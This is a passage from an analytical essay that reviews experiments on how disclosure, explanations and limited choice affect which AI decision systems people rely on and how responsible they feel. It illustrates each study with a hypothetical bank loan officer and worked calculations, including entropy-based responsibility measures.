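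Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and nobody told participants how many. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons, because a system can do well in tests and badly on new cases. Participants could therefore be certain which kind a system was only when its score was low, which always meant a lemon. The systems changed after every decision, so participants could not find a good one and stick with it.

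The accuracy scores made people better at choosing a system. The last column, which is arithmetic and not a result of the study, gives the share of lemons someone would get by picking at random among the high-scoring systems.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Delegations that went to a lemon, names only | Delegations that went to a lemon, accuracy shown | Random pick among high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
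| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

When six of the ten systems were lemons, participants did about as well as the scores allowed. Erlei and colleagues report a shortfall of 15 percentage points, and of 55 points with nine lemons, but they seem to have counted the high-scoring lemons as a share of all ten systems. Someone who sensibly ignores the low scorers chooses from a smaller group, and high-scoring lemons make up a larger share of it. Participants do seem to have had more trouble using the scores with nine lemons, but the difference is smaller than those figures suggest.

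Showing participants the systems' accuracy scores did not reliably change how often they delegated. Across the groups with and without scores, participants delegated about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% when there were six and 33% when there were nine. The scores helped participants choose better systems. Those who saw them got roughly 1.2 more decisions right out of ten with three lemons and 0.8 more with six, but had no reliable gain with nine. Experience was a poor substitute for the scores, since participants overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their guesses did not improve much over the rounds.

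Another group of 30 people faced nine lemons but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good system with certainty. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, though delegating all of them would have earned them more. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the systems, but the experiment did not measure any of these.

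The study also did not measure responsibility. A wrong answer cost participants a few pence, and they had no patient or applicant to face. Prices and sellers were fixed, so the study could not test whether good developers would leave the market. The lemons were also unrealistically bad, since a tool that is right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions does far worse than chance. The finding most relevant to the officer is that information can greatly improve people's choice of which systems to rely on while leaving their overall reliance about the same.

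### When the officer would sign

The same could be true of accepting responsibility. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from any study.

Suppose that the bank's system errs in either 2% or 20% of cases, each equally likely. Every error costs the signing officer 10, in units that combine lost pay, damaged reputation and a bad conscience. If she knows which system she has, signing a decision costs her on average 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 with the good one and 0.20 × 10 = 2 with the bad one. If she does not know, the expected cost is halfway between:

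0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.1

She signs if signing is worth more to her than the loss she expects from it. If signing is worth 0.8, she refuses when she doesn't know the error rate, even if the system is good. This is Akerlof's problem, with her signature in place of the bank's money. Once somebody tells her the error rate, she signs for the good system and refuses the bad one. If signing is worth 1.5, she signs without knowing the error rate, but refuses the bad system once she knows it.

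| Worth of signing | Error rate unknown | Error rate known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | refuses | refuses both systems |
| 0.8 | refuses | signs for the good system only |
| 1.5 | signs | signs for the good system only |
| 2.5 | signs | signs for both systems |

Disclosure therefore makes acceptance depend on whether the system is good, but it need not raise acceptance overall. In a bank where half the officers value signing at 0.8 and half at 1.5, half of them would sign without disclosure. With disclosure, all of them would sign if the system is good and none if it is bad. If the two cases are equally likely, half would still sign on average. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that disclosure had no effect, even though it changed what every officer did and cut errors among signed decisions from 11% to 2%.

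In both middle rows, the officer is better off with the information. For example, an officer who values signing at 1.5 expects to gain 0.4 per decision without it and 0.65 with it. This assumes that an error is equally bad for her whether or not she knew the risk. If her managers were more lenient with an officer who could not have known, she might prefer not to be told.

### Certificates, warranties and monitoring

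In theory, developers should disclose voluntarily. The developer of the best system publishes its error rates, buyers assume that developers who don't publish have worse systems, the next best developer then publishes too, and so on until only the worst does not. Erlei and colleagues note that in practice this process often stops early. Sellers advertise flattering results, hide unflattering ones or make the information needlessly complicated. Voluntary nutrition labels tend to appear on good products but are often missing from bad ones.

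Disclosure also leaves the officer to interpret what she reads, whereas with certification a third party examines the system and gives a simple verdict. Dowding and Taylor, like Ross, think that outside checks can often replace the user's own understanding, as safety standards do for airline passengers. But aircraft inspectors understand planes, while no expert fully understands a complex model, so Dowding and Taylor recommend testing from the outside. They cite an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent American employers identical fictional CVs under different names and found that applicants with stereotypically white names were 50% more likely to be invited to interview. An auditor could submit the roofer's application twice, changing only the postcode.

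A certificate is less informative when bad systems are common. In the Delft experiment, seven out of eight systems with a high accuracy score were good when bad systems were rare, but only one out of four was good when they were common, although the test was equally strict. A certificate also gives the officer nothing specific to tell the roofer. Herbert's hiring system was accredited, and he still could not explain April's rejection.

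A warranty can reveal quality without inspection. *Agency Theory*, an overview in Newcastle University's online collection of theories, explains that principals can learn from signals such as certifications and audited track records when these are costly to fake. To continue the illustration, suppose a developer promises to pay 10 for each error. The promise costs the maker of the good system 0.2 per decision and the maker of the bad one 2. If banks will pay 1 extra per decision for a system with a warranty, only the maker of the good system profits from offering it, so the offer identifies the good system.

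But this depends on people finding the errors, and wrongful refusals are hard to find. If only one in twenty were found, the promise would cost the bad maker 0.1 per decision, and it could afford to make the same offer. A warranty that repaid the officer's losses in full would also give her less reason to read the file. The roofer also wants to know why he was refused, and a payment from the developer would not explain that.

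After the purchase, the bank could monitor the system by having a second officer decide a random sample of applications without seeing the score, or by lending to a few applicants the system would refuse and seeing who repays. These loans would provide the missing evidence about wrongful refusals, but some would go bad. *Agency Theory*'s warnings about effort that is costly to observe also apply to the developer, who may neglect the system once the bank has paid. One answer is bonding, in which an agent puts up something, such as a deposit, that it loses if it performs badly. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), monitoring and bonding reduce the loss from delegation but do not eliminate it.

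Someone also has to want the information enough to pay for it. Dowding and Taylor expect a market in evaluations to develop where users bear the harm themselves, because they will pay to avoid it. They set aside harms to people who have no say in whether or how an organisation uses the algorithm. The roofer is one of these people. Unless wrongly refusing him costs the bank money, neither the bank nor the developer has much financial reason to look for the mistake. Making the officer answerable is one way to attach a penalty to it, but the penalty falls on the person least able to order an audit.

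### Interests and blame

A scoring system can be compared to a mechanic even though the mechanic wants money and the system wants nothing. Dowding and Taylor agree that algorithms lack the psychology behind human interests, and by an algorithm's "opportunism" they mean only that its decisions diverge from what the principal would prefer. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) defends the comparison better by arguing that if both sides had the same information, the principal could in theory write a contract that made even a selfish agent serve her. An agent whose incentives match hers exactly may still do what she does not want, because one of them lacks information. Conflicting interests are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem.

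The objection holds for some of the remedies. A bonus or a threat of dismissal may motivate a mechanic, but a finished scoring model does not respond to either. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* proposes restricting the possible outcomes and designing incentives to reduce the losses when AI agents delegate to one another. Restrictions are more practical for the bank's system. The bank could, for instance, stop it from refusing any self-employed applicant until a person has reviewed the file. Financial incentives should apply to the developer, who can respond to them, which is another reason to distinguish the company from the system.

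A more troubling objection is that disclosure can shift blame to the officer without helping her. She could not have known the error rates while they were secret, but once the bank has emailed her a forty-page document, it can say that she should have known, even if she lacked the time to read it or the training to understand it. Disclosure rules such as those in the EU's AI Act could have this effect if providers treat them as a formality. In the illustration, information helped the officer only because she was free to refuse the bad system. It would not help an officer who had to sign regardless of what the document said.

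Erlei and colleagues recommend disclosure through short, interpretable cues next to the decision over exhaustive documentation stored elsewhere. For the officer, that might be a line beside the score of 540 showing how often the system wrongly refuses self-employed applicants. It would be fair to expect her to read it, provided she may also send the file back.

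## Experiments on whether transparency changes how responsible users feel

If information lets users tell a good system from a bad one, it should change which decisions they are willing to answer for. Researchers can test this by giving explanations to only some users and comparing how much responsibility each group accepts. The results so far seem to conflict. In a simulated fire, people made more decisions themselves after seeing the possible consequences. In a car-pricing task, people who found the system clearer held it more responsible for the outcome and also copied more of its mistakes.

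### Taking decisions back from a firefighting robot

For *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) asked 72 people to supervise a simulated firefighting robot. Nearly all participants were under 35 and had a university degree. Each completed two tasks of up to 15 minutes, in which the robot searched for victims in a 14-office building that was partly on fire.

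The task included hard decisions, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim, or whether to put out a fire before evacuating the people beside it. The robot predicted how morally sensitive each decision was, on a scale from 0 to 6, using a formula fitted to ratings from an earlier survey. It made the decision itself if the prediction was below a threshold and handed it to the participant if the prediction was above. Participants could overrule this allocation by taking a decision back from the robot or giving one to it. Each participant worked once with a less autonomous robot (threshold 3.5) and once with a more autonomous one (threshold 5.0).

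Verhagen divided the participants into three groups, balanced for age, attitude to risk and similar traits. They differed in what the robot told them whenever a decision came up:

- One group saw the situation, the two options, the predicted sensitivity and who would decide.
- A second group also saw a chart of how much each feature, such as the temperature, had raised or lowered the predicted sensitivity.
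- A third group saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options instead of the chart.

The main result is that participants who saw consequences overruled the robot more than those who saw features or neither (p < 0.05 for both comparisons), while seeing features made almost no difference. Verhagen measured how often participants left the robot's allocations alone and ranked all 144 scores, two per person, from the least agreement to the most. The average rank was 59 for people who saw consequences, 78 for people who saw features and 80 for people who saw neither. He reports an overall effect size of 0.34 for explanations.

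In a second analysis, Verhagen examined the direction of the overruling. People who saw consequences took more decisions for themselves than expected if explanations had no effect, and people with no extra information took fewer. The association was weak (Cramér's V = 0.086, on a scale from 0 to 1). Verhagen reports it as highly significant (p < 0.0001), but his figures imply that the test pooled about 1,900 decisions. Each participant made about 26 of these, so they were not independent, and the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The comparison of ranks is safer because it uses only two scores per person.

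The interventions are more suggestive. With the more autonomous robot, people who saw consequences took back a larger share of decisions once the predicted sensitivity passed 4.1, while the other two groups did not. The people who saw consequences seem to have stepped in where it mattered most. In the earlier survey, people had become uncomfortable with a machine deciding at a sensitivity of 4.2. Even so, participants overall took back only 27% of the decisions that the more autonomous robot kept at or above that level.

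### Did they feel more responsible?

Verhagen concludes that people take on greater moral responsibility when an agent explains potential consequences. This is plausible if taking responsibility means choosing to make the decision oneself, but it has much less support as a claim about what participants felt.

After each task, he asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how morally responsible they held themselves for bad outcomes, such as the loss of victims, and then how responsible they held the robot. But he averaged the two ratings and does not report reversing the second scale. Without that reversal, someone who gave herself 7 and the robot 1 would have the same score, 4, as someone who gave herself 1 and the robot 7, so the average cannot show whether responsibility moved from the robot to the person.

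The average was one of five parts of a score for "meaningful human control". Another part was how well participants understood the robot. The overall score was the lowest of the five parts. Responsibility was the lowest in only 12% of cases, so even a large change in it would usually have left the overall score unchanged. Explanations had no reliable effect on the overall score (p = 0.17). Verhagen did not compare the groups' responsibility ratings on their own.

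In interviews with 22 of the participants, people in the consequences group gave five reasons for taking decisions back that concerned human control and responsibility, while people without extra information gave none. The features group gave four, even though it behaved almost exactly like the group with no extra information. These numbers are too small to support much.

Participants may also have taken decisions back because they felt able to make them. Someone who knows that a victim could die if firefighters wait, and that a firefighter could be trapped if they go in, has enough information to choose, unlike someone who knows only that the temperature raised the sensitivity score. Lost trust in the robot seems a less likely explanation, since the three groups' trust ratings did not reliably differ.

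The consequences also revealed very little about the robot. Verhagen wrote them by hand before the experiment, from his knowledge of the tasks, and an opaque robot could have displayed the same text. The features chart did show how the robot reached its prediction, but it changed almost nothing. To apply this result, the bank would add a warning to the officer's screen that a refusal could put the roofer out of business. She might well read his file more carefully, but she still wouldn't know where the 540 came from.

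### Twelve car prices

Verhagen warns against explanations that lead people to hold the agent accountable instead of themselves. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, think explanations can have this effect. They recruited 200 people online and showed each person twelve cars. Participants judged whether each car's market value was above or below $15,000, using a recommendation from an AI system. Of the 200, 102 saw an explanation with each recommendation and 98 did not. Nobody learned during the experiment whether their answers were right.

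The explanations used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that takes the difference between a model's prediction and its average prediction and divides it among the input features. Each feature's share shows how far it moved the prediction up or down. A feature's effect often depends on which other features the model already takes into account, so SHAP averages the effect over the possible orders in which the features can be added.

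Suppose a model's average price for a car is $15,000. It would predict $12,000 if it took only the car's age into account, $13,000 if it took only the mileage into account, and $11,000 with both. (These figures are invented.)

| Order | Effect of age | Effect of mileage |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | −$3,000 | −$1,000 |
| Mileage first | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Average | −$2,500 | −$1,500 |

The two averages add up to −$4,000, which is the gap between $15,000 and $11,000. The model in the experiment predicted only "above" or "below", but the principle is the same. At the bank, a SHAP explanation might start from an average score of 620, subtract 50 points for late payments and 40 for frequent changes of trade, and add 10 for savings, which gives the roofer's score of 540.

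Matschak and colleagues studied "consultations", their term for cases in which someone changes their mind because of the AI. In a positive consultation, a person replaces a wrong judgement with the AI's correct one. In a negative consultation, a person replaces a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one, for example by correctly judging a car to be worth more than $15,000 and then changing the answer because the AI recommends "below". Negative consultations are a narrow kind of overreliance, because they exclude people who were wrong from the start and whose mistake the AI confirmed.

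The researchers expected explanations to have two effects. A user who sees the system's reasoning might notice a flaw and keep her own answer. But she might also start to treat the system as a colleague with its own reasons and leave part of the responsibility to it. Psychologists have found that people think more carefully when they expect to justify a decision, so a user who holds the AI responsible for the outcome may check its work less.

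After the twelve cars, participants filled in a questionnaire about how clear and competent the AI had seemed and how much of the outcome was due to it. Matschak and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to estimate how strongly each measure is associated with the next. The coefficients appear to be standardised, so 0.5 would mean that a rise of one standard deviation in the first measure goes with a rise of half a standard deviation in the second.

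| From | To | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing explanations | Perceived transparency | 0.192 |
| Perceived transparency | Responsibility attributed to the AI | 0.664 |
| Responsibility attributed to the AI | Negative consultations | 0.327 |
| Perceived transparency | Trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | Negative consultations | 0.265 |
| Perceived transparency | Negative consultations, directly | −0.255 |

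The last row is the benefit that designers hope for. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it clearer made fewer negative consultations. But people who found it clearer usually also trusted it more and held it more responsible. Multiplying along each route gives its contribution:

- through responsibility: 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217
- through trust: 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211
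- directly: −0.255
- in total: 0.217 + 0.211 − 0.255 = 0.173

On balance, people who found the AI clearer abandoned more correct answers for wrong ones. They also made more positive consultations, and the total was almost the same, at 0.174. They seem to have followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong.

### What the explanations themselves did

The coefficient of 0.664 is large, but it links one questionnaire answer to another. The researchers controlled who saw explanations but not who found the AI clear, and most of the variation in perceived transparency was unrelated to the explanations. Estimating the effect of the explanations requires multiplying by the first coefficient, 0.192. This gives an implied effect of about 0.13 (0.192 × 0.664) on responsibility attributed to the AI and about 0.03 (0.192 × 0.173) on negative consultations.

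The raw correlations are consistent with this. Seeing explanations correlated only 0.10 with the responsibility that participants attributed to the AI, a difference of about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. With 200 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The evidence from Matschak and colleagues shows that people who call an AI clear also tend to call it responsible, but it does not show that giving people explanations makes them attribute more responsibility to the AI.

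Perceived transparency, trust and attributed responsibility might be correlated because participants' overall opinion of the AI influenced their answers about all three. All three were measured in the same questionnaire, on which participants agreed or disagreed with mostly favourable statements about the AI. One of the statements about responsibility, for example, was that the AI should get credit for most of what was accomplished. Participants who were impressed by the AI would tend to agree with all of these statements more than those who disliked it. Statistical tests suggested that the three scales measure different things, but this does not rule out a shared cause.

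Another problem is that participants answered the questionnaire after they had judged all the cars. Someone who had changed four answers on the AI's advice could accurately say that the outcome was largely due to it. Her behaviour would then explain her rating, not the reverse. The researchers tested some alternative models, including one in which trust and attributed responsibility influence each other, but they do not report one in which following the AI leads people to hold it responsible.

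The AI was also unusually inaccurate. The underlying model classified 98% of test cars correctly, but the researchers altered its input data until half of its recommendations were wrong, which is no better than chance on a question with two possible answers. Participants made an average of 1.0 negative and 0.6 positive consultations in twelve decisions, so the advice left them slightly worse off. If the system had been right nine times out of ten, the same willingness to change their minds would mostly have helped them. Matschak and colleagues reasonably chose 50% to get equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, but their results therefore cannot show how much harm explanations would do with a system accurate enough for a bank to buy.

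Finally, none of the four statements about responsibility mentioned the participant. They concerned how far the outcome was due to the AI, so a high score does not show how responsible the participant felt. Holding one person more responsible does not require holding another less responsible. The officer may well believe both that the developer is largely responsible for the roofer's score and that she herself is fully responsible for signing the refusal.

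Their practical recommendations are sensible even if the causal explanation is uncertain. They suggest that users record their own judgement before seeing an explanation, that the screen remind users that the final decision is theirs, and that anyone who switches to the AI's answer be required to say why. They did not test whether these measures work.

### Whose decision it feels like

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking users about themselves. They gave 557 business students in the United States a series of imagined decisions about matters such as hiring, budgets and suppliers, each with an AI recommendation. About half the students saw six to eight bullet points of reasons with each recommendation, while the others saw only a brief statement.

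After each scenario, the students rated seven statements from 1 to 5. Most were about ownership and control, such as whether the decision would feel like their own, and one was "I would be personally responsible for the consequences". The average score was 3.73 with detailed reasons and 3.84 without, a small difference of 0.19 standard deviations. If one student were picked at random from each group, the one without the reasons would have the higher score about 55% of the time. Scores were lower with detailed reasons in all six scenarios for which Margondai and colleagues report results, but the difference was statistically reliable in only two.

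The paper averages the statement about personal responsibility with the other six and does not report it separately. But participants also answered a separate question at the end about responsibility when working with AI. The average answer was 3.45 with detailed reasons and 3.54 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36).

The students may have felt less ownership because the bullet points left them with less to do. All the reasons supported the recommendation, so a student who read eight of them might have felt that someone had already made the decision and only wanted her approval. Margondai and colleagues suggest something similar. If so, the one-sidedness of the reasons may matter more than their detail. A list of the system's objectives and weak spots would also be transparent, but it would give the user something to judge.

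The result poses a problem for Zeiser's argument that a person must know the values built into a recommendation to make the decision her own, because the students knew more about the reasons but felt slightly less ownership. Zeiser could reply that feeling ownership differs from having it. A student who follows a recommendation given without reasons may feel that the choice is entirely hers only because she cannot see how much of it the system made.

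Margondai and colleagues also claim that personality reverses the effect, because students who scored high on openness to experience felt more ownership with detailed reasons. The averages were 3.95 and 3.89, in groups of 81 and 101 people. A gap that small could easily arise by chance, especially because the researchers compared many subgroups, so it would be premature for a bank to tailor explanations to its officers' personalities.

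### Blame for other people

Researchers have also studied how people distribute blame when a decision involves both humans and a machine. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. Participants gave a more autonomous robot more of the credit and blame, and gave themselves and the other participants less. When the robot explained itself, they blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot any less. The explanation had a larger effect when the robot was more autonomous.

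One possible reason is that people look for somebody to blame when a machine does something odd. If the machine explains what it did, they no longer need to suspect a colleague. Transparency would then protect colleagues from unfair blame, which could matter at the bank, where a baffling refusal may lead the manager to suspect that the officer typed something wrong. But it wouldn't necessarily make the user more willing to accept her own share of the blame.

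In a master's thesis, *The blame game*, Schneider (2023) studied how outside observers judge a decision made jointly by a manager and an AI system. The observers blamed the manager more than the AI. Whether the AI was a black box or could explain itself made no significant difference, nor did whether the decision turned out well. A null result in a single thesis is weak evidence that explanations have no effect on observers, but it suggests that managers should not expect a more explainable system to relieve them of blame.

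In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima and colleagues (2022) present an argument rather than an experiment. They worry that a system which explains its decisions after the fact may look like an agent that people can blame, which would draw attention away from its developers. They also think explanations could shift responsibility onto the people affected by the decisions, because they seem to have control once they know what the system responds to. If a bank tells a roofer that he would have got a loan had he stayed in one trade for two years, the refusal starts to look like his own fault, even if he changed trades because his employer went bankrupt.

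Schneider's result and Lima and colleagues' argument are relevant to whether a user can safely accept responsibility, though neither concerns how responsible she feels. An officer who expects others to blame her no matter what the system shows her has little reason to want an explanation as protection.

### Explanations, stakes and measures

In the experiments where users themselves dealt with a recommendation or a robot's allocation, the results conflict less than they first appear to. The table compares people who received an explanation with people who did not, and it leaves out associations between questionnaire answers.

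| Experiment | What the explanation showed | What the researchers measured | Difference it made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhagen | Consequences of both options | How often people left the robot's allocation alone | Less often (average rank 59, against 80) |
| Verhagen | Features behind the prediction | The same | Almost none (78, against 80) |
| Matschak and colleagues | Features behind the recommendation | Responsibility attributed to the AI, from 1 to 7 | About 0.3 points higher, possibly by chance |
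| Margondai and colleagues | Reasons for the recommendation | Ownership and control, from 1 to 5 | 0.11 points lower |
| Margondai and colleagues | Reasons for the recommendation | Responsibility when working with AI | 0.09 points lower, possibly by chance |

The kind of explanation probably accounts for much of the apparent conflict. Verhagen also used SHAP to produce his features charts, so the second and third rows cover similar explanations, and in both cases the effect was small or absent. The only clear increase in taking responsibility came from text about what could happen to victims and firefighters. That text may have done more to make users feel the choice was theirs because it directed their attention to the people affected by the decision, whereas a list of features directs it to the system.

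The stakes could also matter. In Verhagen's experiment, the consequences group stepped in more often as the decisions became more sensitive, at least with the more autonomous robot. Matschak and colleagues used a task in which mistakes hurt nobody, and they caution against applying their results where people perceive a real risk. Margondai and colleagues found a similarly small drop in ownership for routine decisions and complex ones, such as hiring an executive. However, complex decisions don't necessarily have high stakes, and all the decisions in their study were hypothetical.

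These experiments cannot show whether the kind of explanation or the stakes made the difference, because the experiment that showed consequences also had lives at stake. An experiment with loan officers could separate the two. Researchers could show some officers the features behind a refusal and others its likely consequences for the applicant, and give each officer applications for both small loans to buy a sofa and large loans on which a business depends. If seeing the consequences made officers more willing to take over a file even for the sofa loans, the kind of explanation would matter by itself. If it had this effect only for the business loans, the stakes would matter too.

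The studies also measure different things, which alone would be enough to explain why their results look contradictory. Taking a decision back, calling the AI the cause of an outcome and feeling ownership of a choice are distinct, and the same officer could do all three. After reading that late payments lowered the roofer's score, she might say that the system produced the refusal, feel that the decision was slightly less her own, and still insist on reviewing the file because he could lose his business. Results would be easier to compare if researchers asked users separately how responsible they, the system, its developer and their employer are, and reported each answer. Verhagen asked two of these questions and could have compared the groups' answers.

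### Ratings and real costs

None of the experiments in the table asked people to accept real consequences for being responsible. Participants who said they were responsible for the death of a simulated victim lost nothing by saying so. Taking decisions back from Verhagen's robot at least required effort, because participants had to make more choices under time pressure. Otherwise the experiments relied on ratings, which people can raise because they want to sound conscientious.

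In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman examined whether people use AI to unload some of their responsibility for a selfish choice. They gave participants $10 to divide between themselves and another person. Participants could involve ChatGPT in the decision, but the experiment then took them longer. Those who gave up the extra time showed that involving the AI was worth something to them, which a questionnaire answer would not show. The study was about delegation, but a similar time requirement could show whether transparency makes people readier to keep responsibility.

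For example, suppose a participant sees a recommendation and may either sign it or pass. If she signs, she earns 20p when the recommendation is right and loses £1 when it is wrong. If she passes, nothing happens. Suppose also that the system errs in either 2% or 20% of cases, each equally likely, as in the earlier illustration. Her average gain from signing would then be:

- good system: 0.98 × 20p − 0.02 × 100p = 17.6p
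- bad system: 0.80 × 20p − 0.20 × 100p = −4p
- system of unknown quality: 0.89 × 20p − 0.11 × 100p = 6.8p

Someone who cares only about the money would therefore sign for both systems unless an explanation let her tell them apart, in which case she would sign only for the good one. If she still signed for both but reported feeling more confident, the explanation would have reassured her without helping her distinguish the systems. Matschak and colleagues used only a bad system. Verhagen's robots both followed the same firefighting guidelines and differed only in how many decisions they made themselves. Neither experiment could therefore test whether people's acceptance of responsibility depends on how good the system is.

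Money has its own drawback, because a participant may sign as a gamble and could lose £1 without feeling that she owes anybody an answer. A closer test would require everyone who signs to write to the applicant under their own name, give the reasons for the refusal and respond to any reply. Researchers could then count how many people sign with and without an explanation, and assess whether the letters contain reasons that the applicant could check or dispute.

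## How choice and relative skill change felt responsibility

The loan officer might understand perfectly why the roofer was refused and still be unable to change the decision. Suppose her screen shows every factor behind his score of 540, including his postcode, but she can only click "confirm". Knowing those factors would not make the refusal her choice. She would meet the knowledge condition for moral responsibility but not the separate control condition, under which a person is responsible only for what she could influence.

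Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish the duties an organisation gives an operator from her actual influence on what happens. They describe three ways she can have the duties without the influence. First, she may lack the authority to act, as when the bank forbids her to overrule the score. Second, she may have the authority but be unable to use it well because the system is opaque, which is the only case where transparency could help. Third, chance may matter far more than anything she does, as when the roofer's repayments depend mostly on whether people are building houses.

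### Six buttons or one

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how losing choices affects people. They analysed answers from 274 people recruited online, who each watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In every video the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant should take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

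A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated their own responsibility, causal role and knowledge, as well as the responsibility of the AI and its developer, on a scale from 1 to 7.

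People with only one action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not reliably differ from one another. Faas and colleagues ranked all the answers and compared the groups' ranks using a test whose statistic, H, is larger when the groups' ranks differ more. Dividing H by 273 (the number of participants minus one) gives the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups. The last column shows this share, which the paper does not report.

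| What participants rated | H | p | Variation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own responsibility | 98.87 | < 0.001 | 36% |
| Their own causal role | 58.58 | < 0.001 | 21% |
| Their own knowledge | 18.56 | < 0.001 | 7% |
| The AI's responsibility | 11.35 | < 0.01 | 4% |

People with only one action said they knew less, even though all the groups watched the same videos and saw the same sensor readings. If anything, they had more information, since the AI had in effect told them that the other five actions were unsafe. Perhaps people feel they understand a situation less when they cannot act on what they understand. The groups differed much more in felt responsibility than in reported knowledge, so a lack of knowledge probably does not explain most of the drop in responsibility.

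Ratings of the developer did not reliably differ between groups. The paper's abstract reports the same for the AI, but its results include the small difference shown in the table, mainly between people with one action and people with six. Either way, participants do not seem to have simply shifted their own responsibility to someone else.

A difference in the groups' earlier mistakes weakens the study more than its use of novices and a simulated drone. People with only one available action made better decisions than everyone else because the AI had removed all the wrong actions. The other groups had therefore crashed more drones through their own mistakes by the time they filled in the questionnaire. Some of the extra responsibility they felt may have come from remembering those mistakes, not from having a choice in the last video. The researchers could check this by comparing only people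 who made no mistakes in the first nine rounds. They also did not ask about the organisation that deployed the drone, which many people might have blamed.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, provided a meaningful choice remains. But cutting the options from six to two did not improve decisions in their experiment. They also warn against "pseudo-choices". Participants offered only one action could reject it, but doing so would not have saved the drone. Across all groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. A bank could offer the officer a pseudo-choice by letting her refer the roofer's file to a manager who always confirms the score. The target that kept UnitedHealth's staff within 1% of nH Predict's estimate came close to removing their other options.

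### How much of a decision is the user's own

Most users have some choice, but not complete freedom. For example, an officer may be allowed to overrule the system but do so only once a week. Douer and Meyer's responsibility quantification model, or ResQu, measures responsibility in such cases as the share of the officer's behavior that can't be predicted from the system's advice alone.

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If X is an action with several possible values, each with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

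H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. For a yes-or-no decision, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, let X be the user's action and Y the system's classification, and define her responsibility as

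Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The result is 0 if the advice completely determines what she does and 1 if her actions are independent of it.

Suppose the system recommends refusing half the applicants and approving the other half, and the officer follows 95% of each kind of recommendation. She also refuses half of them, since 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5, so H(X) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

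H(X|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29

This fits the definition, because both X and Y have two values, and dividing by 1 leaves 0.29 as her responsibility.

| Recommendations she follows | Her responsibility in the model |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 1 |

An officer who overrules one recommendation in twenty therefore scores well above one twentieth, because nobody who sees only the advice can tell which one she will overrule. Dividing by H(X) matters when the system recommends one outcome much more often than the other. If it recommended refusal for only 20% of applicants and she still followed 95% of both the refusal and the approval recommendations, H(X) would be about 0.78 and her score 0.37.

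The model measures causal influence and would be a poor measure of blame. An officer who tossed a coin for every applicant would score 1, while an expert who read every file carefully and nearly always agreed with a good system would score close to 0, even though she would have turned the roofer down without it. The score is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot show how responsible she was for this refusal.

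Douer and Meyer contrast their measure, which is an average, with an earlier model that scores single events. That model gives a person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make her action decisive. If a loan officer and her manager can each block a loan and both do, her decision would matter only if the manager changed his, so she scores 1/2. They prefer an average because they want to help designers compare systems before anyone uses them.

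### Sorting rectangles

Douer and Meyer ran two experiments with students at Tel Aviv University to test whether people behave and feel as the model predicts. The students played quality inspectors who had to accept or reject rectangles shown on a screen. They knew that defective items tended to be longer, but that the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. A red or green light showed the system's classification. After each decision, the students learned whether they had been right, and they gained or lost points.

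In the first experiment, 60 students each used a weak system, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87% of the time. The researchers also varied the students' skill by making the two kinds of rectangle overlap more for half of the students. The model's prediction assumes that a student makes the best use of both the rectangle and the light. "Measured" responsibility applies the formula to what students did. "Felt" responsibility is the average of three ratings, each from 1 to 7, that students gave for how much they, rather than the system, had contributed.

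| Student's own skill | System | Predicted | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

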